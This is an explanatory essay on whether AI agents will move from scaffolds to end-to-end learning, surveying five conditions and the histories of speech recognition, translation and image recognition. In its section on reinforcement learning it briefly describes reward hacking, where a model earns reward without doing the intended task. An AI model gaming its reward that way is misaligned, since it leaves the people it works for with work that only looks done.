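# Why AI agent tasks differ from the fields that end-to-end learning already took over

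## The five conditions and the argument built on them

End-to-end learning trains a single system to go from raw input to final output. A pipeline instead divides the work into separately designed stages, each passing its result to the next. An older speech recogniser, for example, might have had one stage that turned a recording into likely speech sounds, another that looked those sounds up in a pronunciation dictionary, and a third that picked the most plausible sentence. An end-to-end recogniser is a single neural network that turns the recording into text. During the 2010s, end-to-end networks displaced pipelines in speech recognition, translation and image recognition, and at Go and chess, learned programs overtook those that judged positions by rules people had written.

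People disagree about whether AI agents will go the same way. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting, seeing the result and acting again. A coding agent fixing a bug opens some files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries another change. Its core is a language model, which by itself only takes in text and puts out text. The rest, called the scaffold or harness, is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that developers put around the model to make it an agent. The coding agent's scaffold consists of its standing instructions, the list of commands the model can use, the program that runs them and the rule for when to stop. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines "harness" more narrowly as the loop that calls the model and carries out its tool calls, though the makers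 of products such as Claude Code use the word for everything except the model.

In *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of agent research, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use a formula to distinguish the two ways of building an agent. A model with parameters θ has a policy, π_θ, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In a pipeline-based agent, the action is a = f(π_θ), where f is hand-written logic that decides when to call the model and what to do with its answer. In what they call a model-native agent, there is no f. The agent's policy is π_θ itself, and training has put planning, tool use and memory handling into θ. Taken literally, this is an ideal, because a model can only output text requesting a command, and some program still has to run it. The open question is how many of the decisions in f will move into the model.

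### The argument by analogy

The historical half of the argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then progress levelled off, and a more general method that could use ever more computation overtook those programs.

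On this reading, a scaffold is the latest form of built-in knowledge. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, compares today's scaffolds to earlier ones in the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Before reasoning models existed, developers built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning out of it. Reasoning models could then do this when given only the question, and the extra machinery often made them worse. Brown expects today's scaffolds to be "washed away by scale" too. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026), an essay for developers, predicts that the next generation of models will absorb almost all harness code.

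Sutton's history supports using methods that improve with more computation, but it takes a further step to conclude that one trained system will replace every hand-made stage. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and very little on learning. The vision networks Sutton praises kept a built-in assumption, convolution, which makes a network detect the same patterns everywhere in a picture.

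Measurements of current scaffolds are inconclusive. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and found that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared scaffolds by time horizon, roughly the length of task that a model can complete, in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It found that the specialised scaffolds Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models did no better than METR's default ones, at least with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The two findings are compatible if a badly matched scaffold lowers performance a lot while an elaborate one improves little on a competent plain one.

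### The objection

The usual reply is that the earlier fields had advantages that agent tasks lack. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives a recent version of this argument. Mathematics problems, coding benchmarks and simulated games are self-contained, and a program can restart them and try again millions of times. An agent that phones a bank to settle a billing dispute makes a real call each time, often with consequences it cannot undo.

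People who expect learning to take over agent tasks make the same observation. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) concede that the systems that mastered board games and video games did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones. A task is open-ended if nobody has fixed in advance its steps, its tools or what counts as an acceptable result. Silver and Sutton think agents can now learn such tasks by taking their rewards from measurable effects in the world, such as exam results or a user's resting heart rate. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether anything can close the gap between closed and open-ended problems.

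Spelled out, the objection names five conditions.

Abundant paired data means many examples that pair an input with the desired output. For speech recognition, these are recordings with their transcripts. For an agent that writes research reports, an example would have to include every search, every page read and every change of plan. Sang and colleagues judge such complete records prohibitively expensive for people to write, and often infeasible.

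An interface is the form of a system's inputs and its outputs or actions, and in the earlier fields it was fixed. A Go position is always 361 points, each empty, black or white. A web page can differ between two runs of the same task because of a new layout, a pop-up or a backend update. This may be the weakest of the five differences, because Sang and colleagues themselves argue that language gives models a universal interface, since task descriptions, tool calls and results can all be written as text.

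The third condition is a cheap simulator. An environment is the setting in which an agent practises, including its tasks, its tools and a way to score attempts. A simulator is an environment that a program runs, so the agent can repeat attempts without affecting the real world. The rules of Go are enough to build one, but real apps are slow and expensive to practise on. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) estimate in *GUI-GENESIS* that an agent needs one to ten million steps of practice, with a single step often taking seconds. Even at one second each, ten million steps in a row would take 116 days. Running 100 cloud machines in parallel is faster but costs about $24,000 a day.

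The next condition is a dense automatic metric. Automatic means that a program can compute the score without a human judge, and dense means that a score arrives for every example or every step, not just once at the end of a long effort. In image recognition, each picture has a label, and a program counts the correct predictions. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes the opposite situation in open-ended tasks, where success is often ambiguous and has several dimensions, and different answers may be valid while each satisfies only part of the request.

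The last condition is that errors are reversible, meaning the system can undo them or start again without lasting harm. A speech recogniser that garbles a training recording does no harm, but an agent that calls a customer who has asked not to hear from the company can't undo the call. A simulator makes errors reversible during training but not once the agent is deployed, which is why this condition is listed separately.

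### Two ways of learning

The conditions serve different kinds of training. Supervised learning trains a model to imitate recorded outputs. For each input in the paired data, the training program compares the model's output with the recorded one and adjusts the parameters to make the recorded output more probable. This comparison requires a recorded output for each input.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial, making behaviour more likely when it earns more reward. Each attempt from start to finish, called an episode or rollout, receives a score. In the notation of Sang and colleagues, the goal is to find the parameters θ that maximise E[R(τ)], the average reward R over episodes τ that the model produces. Instead of recorded answers, this requires somebody to supply a reward and an environment that can produce the episodes. The reward is often an outcome reward, a single score given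 at the end of the episode by a verifier, which is a program or model that decides whether the attempt succeeded. A poor verifier makes reward hacking more likely, where the model earns the reward without doing the intended task.

Without a dense score, an agent that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. Many current methods run a group of episodes on the same task and compare each one's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, as Li and Shi explain, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Suppose an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts and practises in groups of eight. About 99 groups in 100 then contain no success at all. Go programs avoid this problem when they learn by self-play, meaning games against themselves, because one side always wins. Language-model agents get help from pretraining, which is missing from the list of five conditions.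 In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of general data, so it does not begin its practice with random moves.

Set against the earlier fields, the list looks like this. The last column concerns errors made in training.

| Field | Paired data | Fixed interface | Cheap simulator | Dense automatic metric | Reversible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Yes: recordings with transcripts | Yes: sound in, text out | No | Yes: wrong words per recording | Yes |
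| Translation | Yes: the same text in two languages | Yes: text in, text out | No | Roughly: overlap with a human translation | Yes |
| Image recognition | Yes, after people had labelled the pictures | Yes: pixels in, label out | No | Yes: right or wrong per picture | Yes |
| Go | Not needed once self-play worked | Yes: board in, move out | Yes: the rules of the game | No: automatic, but one result per game | Yes |

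No field met all five conditions. Speech, translation and vision needed no simulator because a program can train on a recorded dataset as many times as necessary. Go eventually needed no human examples because the simulator produced new games. In an interview, Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says a problem suits present techniques if it has a vast space of possible solutions, a clear objective, and enough data or a simulator, ideally both. The objection therefore has to show that agent tasks fall short of both what imitation needs and what practice needs, since end-to-end learning took over the earlier fields without all five conditions.

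### Two accounts of what learning needs

The classic account for imitation is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, an essay by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira that Pereira (2009) announced on Google Research's blog. The three Google researchers asked why speech recognition and translation had become the biggest successes of machine learning on language. Both tasks are much harder than, say, sorting documents by topic, but their input-output pairs already exist "in the wild" because people translate and transcribe every day for others who need the result. News agencies and the European Union publish in several languages, and broadcasters caption their programmes. Nobody routinely marks the parts of speech in a sentence, so a training set for that task requires skilled annotators, who are slow and expensive and often disagree.

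By this standard, agent tasks fall in between. Programmers submit code and analysts file reports every day, so finished products are plentiful, but the steps that led to them mostly go unrecorded. The essay also gives a reason not to rest the whole explanation on data. The translation systems it praises were mostly huge tables of memorised phrases, not end-to-end networks, so translated sentence pairs were already abundant some years before end-to-end learning took over.

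In *Verifiability* (2025), AI researcher Andrej Karpathy lists three requirements for an environment in which a model can learn by practice. It must be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score any attempt. These correspond closely to reversible errors, an efficient simulator and an automatic metric. Karpathy does not require paired data, a fixed interface or a dense reward. He expects AI to progress quickly on tasks that meet the three requirements, possibly surpassing the best human experts, and to lag on other tasks, where it depends on imitation or on whatever carries over from other training. Brown disagrees about those other tasks, citing OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that writes research reports, as proof that models can do very well where success has no easily verifiable measure.

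### How a case can test a condition

Resolving disagreements like this requires cases, which can show that a condition was not necessary or not sufficient for learning to win. Learning won in Go without human examples, so they are not necessary. Translation systems had paired data in 2009, but end-to-end learning had not yet taken over, so paired data alone was not sufficient.

Both inferences need some care. A field may lack a condition but have a substitute, meaning something made to stand in for it, such as a copy of a website used in place of the real one. Self-play is a substitute for recorded human games, so Go shows that a program can learn without those games, not that it can learn without examples. Conditions also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to credit a win to any one of them. Losses are more informative because a single loss can show that several conditions together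 are not enough. The dungeon game NetHack has a simulator that takes little compute to run, a running score and errors that affect only the current game, yet hand-written programs still beat learned ones at it in a 2021 competition.

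## How much paired data speech recognition and translation needed

In speech recognition and translation, researchers trained pipelines and end-to-end networks on the same paired data, then repeated the comparison with less of it. Their results put numbers on the first of the five conditions, but the amount of data needed fell as the networks improved. In 2017 a neural translation system needed about 15 million words of translated text to outperform the older pipeline systems, and two years later a better-built one needed 100,000 or fewer. The best translators today are general language models trained mainly on ordinary text.

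### How the two fields keep score

Speech researchers count word errors. A program lines up the recogniser's text with a human transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. If the recogniser substituted S words, left out D and inserted I, and the transcript has N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

If somebody says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser outputs "turn of the kitchen lights", two of the five words are wrong, so the word error rate is 40%.

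Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many good translations. The usual measure for most of the period, BLEU, rewards overlap with a translation that a person wrote. For each length n from one to four words, let p_n be the share of the n-word sequences in the system's output that also occur in the human version. Then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the human version, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the human version and c is the length of the output.

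BLEU is a rough measure. Suppose the human translation is "the committee will vote on the proposal tomorrow" and the system's is "the committee votes on the proposal tomorrow". Six of the system's seven words match, as do four of its six word pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four quadruples. The penalty for brevity multiplies the score by 0.87, so a translation with nothing wrong in it scores 42 out of 100. Researchers therefore compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such accidents partly even out. They compare systems only on the same test set, since a score of 30 in Spanish does not mean the same quality as a score of 30 in German.

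### Speech: the same 960 hours, and 12,500

The pipeline that end-to-end speech recognition had to outperform was already partly learned. *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, a survey by Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), calls the stage that handles speech sounds the acoustic model and the stage that estimates how likely a word sequence is the language model. Neural networks were first added to the pipeline one part at a time, without changing its structure. The result is called a hybrid system because a neural network supplies the probabilities, while a hidden Markov model, an older statistical model that steps through the sounds of a word in order, accounts for differences in speaking speed.

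Much of the improvement in speech recognition that people credit to end-to-end learning came from learning inside a pipeline. In *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019) used LibriSpeech, a collection of 960 hours of people reading English books aloud. When they replaced the older acoustic model with a neural network and kept the rest of the pipeline, the word error rate fell from about 8.5% to 4.4% on the "clean" test set and from about 23% to 10% on the "other" set, which has poorer audio and transcripts.

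Lüscher and colleagues then built an end-to-end attention model for comparison. One part of the network encodes the recording, and another writes the transcript one word piece at a time, giving the most weight at each step to the most relevant stretches of sound. The model needs no pronunciation dictionary or table of speech sounds. With every improvement they could find for each design, the hybrid made over 15% fewer errors than the attention model on the clean set and over 40% fewer on the other set.

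When simpler versions of both systems were trained on 100 hours, the attention model got 14.7% of words wrong on the clean set and the hybrid got 5.8%. When trained on all 960 hours, they got 4.8% and 4.4% wrong. Nearly ten times the data almost closed the gap on clean speech, but not on the harder recordings.

This comparison slightly favors the pipeline, because only the hybrid had a separate language model. But that is a real advantage of pipelines, which can train one stage on plain text and another on recordings. LibriSpeech comes with about 800 million words of plain text for training language models, while its transcripts contain only about 10 million. A network trained end to end on transcribed recordings has no obvious way to use text without sound, and Prabhavalkar and colleagues list this among the main challenges of the end-to-end approach. So end-to-end networks seem to need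 more paired data partly because they can't use unpaired data.

Google had much more paired data. Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-the-Art Speech Recognition with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, trained an attention model on about 12,500 hours of voice searches, some 15 million utterances transcribed by hand. Its word error rate was 5.6% on voice search, against 6.7% for the company's production system, and 4.1% on dictation, against 5.0%. Both systems used a large separate language model to re-rank their best guesses, so the attention model was not strictly end-to-end. Without re-ranking, its error rate on voice search was 5.8%, still lower than the production system's.

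| Transcribed speech | Pipeline, word error rate | End-to-end, word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours of LibriSpeech, simple versions | 5.8% clean, 18.6% other | 14.7% clean, 40.8% other |
| 960 hours of LibriSpeech, simple versions | 4.4% clean, 10.0% other | 4.8% clean, 15.4% other |
| 960 hours of LibriSpeech, best versions | 2.3% clean, 5.0% other | 2.8% clean, 9.3% other |
| About 12,500 hours of voice search | 6.7% | 5.6% |

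This table doesn't establish a threshold between 960 and 12,500 hours, because the last row comes from another laboratory and another kind of speech, and later end-to-end models overturned the LibriSpeech result. Lüscher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2019 an end-to-end model from Google had already reached error rates of 2.5% and 5.8% on the same 960 hours, though it was still behind the best hybrid. It used a method called SpecAugment, which blanks out random stretches of time and bands of pitch in each training recording, so that the network trains on a slightly different version on every pass and can't simply memorise it. In 2020 Google's Conformer, a network with a better internal design that also used SpecAugment, reached 1.9% and 3.9% with the help of a language model. This put the end-to-end approach ahead without more transcribed speech.

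In the same year, Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 cut the need for transcribed speech even more sharply. It first trained on 53,000 hours of recordings without transcripts, by hiding parts of the sound and learning to pick out what belonged in the gaps. With a language model and only ten minutes of transcribed speech, it then reached error rates of 4.8% on the easier test set and 8.2% on the harder one. On the harder set, it made fewer errors than the attention model that Lüscher and colleagues had trained on 960 transcribed hours. Wav2vec 2.0 used far more data in total, but hardly any of it was paired.

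### Translation: where the curves cross

Koehn and Knowles (2017) measured a learning curve for translation in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. They took 385.7 million English words with their Spanish translations and trained a neural system and a phrase-based system on all of the data, on half, on a quarter and so on down to 1/1024. The phrase-based system was the dominant kind of pipeline at the time. It cuts a sentence into short phrases, looks up possible translations in a table compiled from the paired text, and uses a language model to choose a combination that reads well.

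With 1/1024 of the data, about 400,000 words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based system scored 16.4. The neural system improved far faster as data was added and overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words. It led by 25.7 to 24.7 at 24 million words, and by 31.1 to 28.4 with the full dataset.

Neural translation systems trained on too little data can produce fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. Koehn and Knowles give the example of a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election. The system trained on the least data produced good Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With 1/64 of the full data, the system translated the strategy and the re-election correctly but called the strategy Syrian. It had evidently learned to write fluent Spanish well before it could translate the English accurately. A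 phrase-based system with too little data tends to leave words untranslated, so the reader can at least see that something is missing.

Koehn and Knowles's other experiments suggest that word count is the wrong measure of paired data. They trained German-to-English systems on different kinds of text and tested each system on every kind. A neural system trained on 18 million words of European law scored 31.1 on legal text. One trained on 114 million words of film subtitles, about six times as much data, scored 7.0 on the same test. The phrase-based system's score fell about as far, from 34.4 to 9.9, but it still beat the neural system in nearly every case where the training and test texts were of different kinds.

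#### The retest

Two years later, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) questioned the low end of the curve in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*. They pointed out that the earlier neural systems used settings suited to large datasets, and that nobody had adjusted them for small ones. They cut a set of German-to-English TED talk transcripts from 3.2 million words to 100,000.

On the smallest set a neural system with the old settings scored 0.0 and the phrase-based system 15.9. Sennrich and Zhang then changed the neural system step by step:

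| Change to the neural system, each added to the last | BLEU at 100,000 words |
|---|---|
| Old settings | 0.0 |
| Newer network design and standard safeguards against memorising | 7.2 |
| Vocabulary of word pieces cut from 14,000 to 2,000 | 12.1 |
| Smaller batches of examples | 12.4 |
| Many more words and connections dropped at random in training | 15.9 |
| Other settings, such as depth and learning rate | 16.6 |

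The first step, which added 7.2 points, was largely a better network, although people sometimes credit tuning for the improvement. The vocabulary step helped because shorter pieces recur more often. With 14,000 pieces and only 100,000 words of text, many pieces appear too rarely for the network to learn anything about them.

The neural system's 16.6 and the phrase-based system's 15.9 are both poor scores. With all 3.2 million words, the adapted neural system reached 32.8 and the same phrase-based system 26.6, so the neural lead grew from 0.7 points to 6.2. The neural system also won a second test, on Korean to English with about 90,000 sentence pairs, but the scores were even lower, at 10.4 against 6.6. Where a field needs usable output before anyone will switch, how well the neural system translates matters more than how little data it needs to beat the older system, and translation quality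 still depended on the amount of data.

Sennrich and Zhang say that the neural system of 2017 overtook the phrase-based one only beyond 100 million words, but Koehn and Knowles, who tested both, put the crossing at about 15 million. Sennrich and Zhang don't give a reason, but they probably had a different phrase-based system in mind. Koehn and Knowles also tested one whose language model was trained on an additional 2 billion words of Spanish. It scored 30.4 on the full data, close behind the neural system's 31.1, so the neural system must have needed much more data to overtake it. Sennrich and Zhang gave their own phrase-based system no additional text, because neural systems could by then use unpaired text as well. That is fair for their experiment, but it means the drop from 100 million words to 100,000 reflects both better networks and a weaker phrase-based system. If both neural systems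 are compared with the plain phrase-based system, the drop is from 15 million to 100,000, a factor of at least 150, though the languages and test sets differ.

In both speech recognition and translation, the number of paired examples at which end-to-end learning started to win depended on the network, the settings, and how much unpaired data each approach could use. A task therefore probably has no fixed threshold of the kind that critics of end-to-end agents would like to have.

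### Translation without paired text

Once networks could use unpaired text, researchers tried training them without any paired text. The key technique is back-translation. For example, an existing rough English-Spanish system translates a genuine Spanish sentence into poor English, and the network is then trained to recover the original Spanish from it. The target output is a sentence a person wrote, even though the input is faulty, and the inputs get better as the system improves.

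Researchers first used back-translation to supplement a small supply of real pairs. In 2018 several groups showed that it could work with none. They built the first rough system by matching up the two vocabularies without a dictionary, which is possible because words stand in similar relations to one another in different languages. In the terms of the previous section, back-translation is a substitute because it manufactures the pairs. Sennrich and Zhang note that it works worse when the two languages build their words very differently or the two collections of text are about different things, and that it needs plenty of text in both languages.

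General language models learned to translate on request mainly from pretraining on huge amounts of text in many languages, without a dedicated collection of sentence pairs as the main source. They may still have seen such pairs, since many web pages exist in two languages and companies seldom publish what they add in later stages of training. The "wild" pairs that Halevy, Norvig and Pereira valued probably still help, but nobody has to collect and align them first.

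The field's main yearly comparison, run by WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, shows how well this works. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems, of which 36 were entered by research teams and 24 were language models and online translation services added by the organisers. Professional annotators marked the errors. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and led in 14 language pairs, while the human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), a set of slides by one of the organisers, adds that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below the large language models on every task. Those services represent the type of system that used to win, neural networks built for translation and trained on paired text. Most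 of the research teams also started from a language model and trained it further.

Automatic rankings from 2026 also support this. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) used two language models to score about 40 systems on 20 of the WMT26 language pairs and on FLORES-200, a separate set of sentences. Hy-MT3 itself is a language model specialised for translation.

| System | FLORES-200, English with 31 other widely used languages | FLORES-200, English with 64 lower-resource languages | WMT26 |
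|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | 94.8 | 92.7 | 85.6 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 66.5 |
| iFlytek Translator | 87.1 | 76.7 | 60.3 |

The middle column is the most relevant to paired data. GPT-6.1 Sol leads Microsoft's service by about 6 points on widely used languages and by more than 14 on languages with little translated text. If language models depended on sentence pairs as much as the older systems did, one would expect both systems' scores to fall by similar amounts on the latter group. Some of the gap may instead come from missing translations, since an empty translation counts as zero and a service may not cover every language.

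These scores come from judges rather than a human ranking and are best read loosely. The highest WMT26 score, 92.6, went to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the two judges. With a different model as judge, its lead disappeared. The reference translations that represent human work have also changed. According to WMT (2026), those for 2026, where they exist, are machine output that people corrected or a program selected. Even so, these effects are too small to explain the gap of more than 20 points between the leading language models and the commercial services.

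*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranked the 2026 entries with another automatic method. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked first. GPT 5.5 and two entrants, Wayfinder and Lumen, were near the top, translations that people wrote from scratch were in the middle, and small open models were near the bottom.

Wayfinder, which ranked near GPT 5.5, is an agentic system that combines several translations and checks the result, according to the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. Other entries in the programme include a "controller-executor-reducer" harness for whole documents and an ensemble of several agents. Machine translation researchers replaced their pipelines with single networks and are now putting scaffolds around those networks, and at least one of the resulting systems is competitive. Older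 methods are still sometimes used where text of any kind is scarce. An entry for Northern Sami, a language with few speakers, combined existing dictionaries and hand-written translation rules.

### Targets and scores

In the objection to end-to-end agents, a dense automatic metric is a separate condition from paired data. In speech and translation, "dense automatic metric" could describe either the network's training target or the score researchers used to compare finished systems.

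The target comes straight out of the paired data. Take a recording or a foreign sentence x and the wanted output y, cut into word pieces y₁, y₂ and so on. At each position t the network sees x and the correct pieces so far, and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x).

Each term in the loss is small when the network gave the right piece a high probability and large when it did not. A 30-word sentence therefore supplies at least 30 corrections, each tied to one place in the output. The full English-Spanish collection of Koehn and Knowles supplied hundreds of millions of corrections. BLEU, by contrast, gives one score for a whole test set and does not show which words to change.

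Neural translation systems were mainly trained on word-by-word targets when they overtook their rivals. Sennrich and Zhang's experiment is a clear example. Their phrase-based system, which lost, set the weights of its components directly to maximise BLEU on a sample of sentences. Their neural system learned from word-by-word targets, and they used BLEU only to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep.

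Google's speech system gives the metric a larger part. Chiu and colleagues trained first on word-piece targets. After several improvements the model stood at 6.7%, level with the production system, though without the re-ranking that the production figure included. They then trained it further on word errors themselves, with the loss

L = E[W(y, y*)] + λ L_targets.

Here W(y, y*) is the number of word errors in a candidate transcript y compared with the human transcript y*, and E is the average over the model's own candidates. The second term keeps some of the original word-piece training, which they found important for stability. This loss lowered the error rate from 6.7% to 5.8%, the largest gain from any single change they made to training.

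The program takes the model's best few transcripts of a recording, counts the errors in each, and subtracts the group's average. It then makes transcripts with fewer errors than average more likely and the others less likely. Many agent-training methods now do something similar with groups of episodes. The procedure worked on a model that already got about 93 words in 100 right, so the transcripts in a group could differ in useful ways. An untrained model would have produced only gibberish to compare.

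End-to-end learning therefore needed the targets before it could take over. It also needed the scores, because without them researchers could not have worked out which changes to keep. Sennrich and Zhang went from 0.0 to 16.6 BLEU entirely through changes that BLEU showed were worth making. A rough measure was enough for this. The Hunyuan team reprints results from WMT's 2026 test of automatic measures against human judgement. When ranking whole systems, a version of BLEU agreed with people almost as well as the best language-model judge did, at 0.885 against 0.924 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It did much worse on individual passages, at 0.566 against 0.744.

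A measure that is good enough for comparing systems can become misleading once developers optimise for it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that automatic scores might favour entrants who generate many translations and use a quality-scoring model to choose among them. Kocmi and colleagues report that Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entry from the Hunyuan family, came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have human judges evaluate every entry, except perhaps obvious outliers, and to stop using automatic scores to drop weak ones.

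Translation could tolerate this because its networks had word-by-word targets and only occasionally needed the score to guide training. When an agent learns from an outcome reward, the same verifier both measures its performance and supplies its training signal. Pretraining has already given the model billions of word-by-word targets, but they are for the text people wrote, not the actions that produced it.

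## How image recognition got its labels and its fixed inputs

Image recognition had ready-made pictures, but people had to supply the labels to pair with them. By 2009 the photo site Flickr held more than 3 billion pictures, few of them reliably labeled with what they showed. Tens of thousands of paid workers labeled the pictures in ImageNet, the dataset on which end-to-end learning took over the field. People also decided in advance what form the inputs and answers would take. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that end-to-end learning depends on such decisions, and that nobody has yet made them for touch.

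### Buying the labels

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began ImageNet in 2007. She took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by concept and nests the concepts, so that "husky" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how her team filled the categories. A program searched the web for each concept using its synonyms, words from the parent concept and translations into other languages, and collected over 10,000 candidate pictures per concept on average. Only about one image-search result in ten was right, so people had to check them all.

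In her slides *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (Li, 2010), Li estimates how long the checking would take:

40,000 concepts × 10,000 pictures × 3 checkers ÷ 2 pictures per second = 600 million seconds.

Labeling the pictures would have taken one person 19 years of work without a break. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, recall that they first tried hiring undergraduates, then considered using algorithms for part of the work. They rejected the algorithms because a machine-made dataset "can only match the best algorithms of the time". Their third attempt used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. ImageNet had no pictures in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million in April 2010. By 2014, it had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet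 Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

The workers read a definition and clicked the pictures that fitted it, so they did not have to name anything. Because people make mistakes and disagree, several workers judged each picture, and the number depended on the concept. Two votes in favour and none against gave a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so the program collected more votes for Burmese cats. When Deng and colleagues had a separate group check 80 categories, 99.7% of the pictures were labelled correctly.

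Halevy, Norvig and Pereira credited the success of speech recognition and translation to pairs of inputs and outputs that already existed. ImageNet showed that a field without such pairs can pay people to make them, as companies now pay people to build practice environments for agents. But ImageNet was affordable because an untrained person could check a picture in about half a second. An agent environment takes a skilled person far longer to make, because it needs working software, realistic tasks and a way to score the result.

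### What the labels made possible

From 2010, the ImageNet team ran a yearly competition on a subset of 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test pictures whose correct label was not among a program's five guesses.

The winner of the 2010 ImageNet challenge had an error rate of 28.2%. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, reached 16.4%, while the runner-up got 26.2% with the same training pictures. By 2014 the best error rate was 6.7%, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that all the top teams relied on convolutional networks. These networks learned directly from the pictures. They replaced systems in which people designed features, such as edges and textures, and a separate program then classified them.

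Labels alone were not enough. The older methods had about as many labelled pictures for two years before AlexNet and improved only slightly. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out that AlexNet's design differed little from the networks Yann LeCun built in the 1990s to read handwriting. But AlexNet was much larger, with 60 million parameters against 60,000 in a 1998 LeCun network, and it ran on graphics chips that did not exist then. The earlier researchers also lacked the labelled pictures.

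The competition also fixed the form of the answer. Its organisers chose the 1,000 categories so that none contained another, and each photograph had one correct label no matter what else was in it. When they added a task for locating the object in 2011, they dropped categories such as "New Zealand beach" because nobody could say exactly where in the picture the beach was. A program never had to decide what kind of answer was wanted, whereas an agent often does.

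### Brooks's argument

Brooks makes his case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay. He has a stake in the question, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and has sought funding from investors who expected humanoids to take over most such work. He accepts that end-to-end learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But he argues that people chose the inputs and outputs, and that in each field they put an engineered front end between the raw signal and the learning.

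Speech recognition software typically boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, and splits each frame into frequency bands. Much of this goes back to telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs in order to fit more calls on a wire.

A camera delivers a picture as a stream of numbers, row after row. Software arranges them in a grid so that neighbouring points are next to each other again, and convolution is then used to detect the same patterns anywhere in the grid. Kunihiko Fukushima designed an early convolutional network in the 1970s, taking the idea from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.

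For language models, a program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list of roughly 50,000. Each token then becomes a list of numbers, 12,288 of them in GPT-3. Tokens depend on writing, a much older invention that lets people communicate with readers far away or years later.

In all three cases, people had already worked out how to capture, store and send a signal, and how to replay it to another person. Brooks then argues that no such tradition exists for touch, since nobody can record what a fingertip feels and play it back to someone else's finger.

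He then argues that skilled hands depend on touch. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes about four times as long. The hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, and video records none of their signals. Brooks concludes that companies such as Figure and Tesla, which train humanoid robots on video of people doing chores, are collecting the wrong data.

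Brooks also thinks their robots are learning the wrong thing. The robots learn a policy that maps the current sensor readings straight to the next action, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

### Learned front ends

The claim about engineered front ends is the easiest to check, and it mostly doesn't hold for later networks. Google's 2020 Vision Transformer cuts a picture into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and learns from the data how they relate to one another, without using convolution. When trained only on the competition's pictures, it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. After pretraining on about 300 million pictures, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks.

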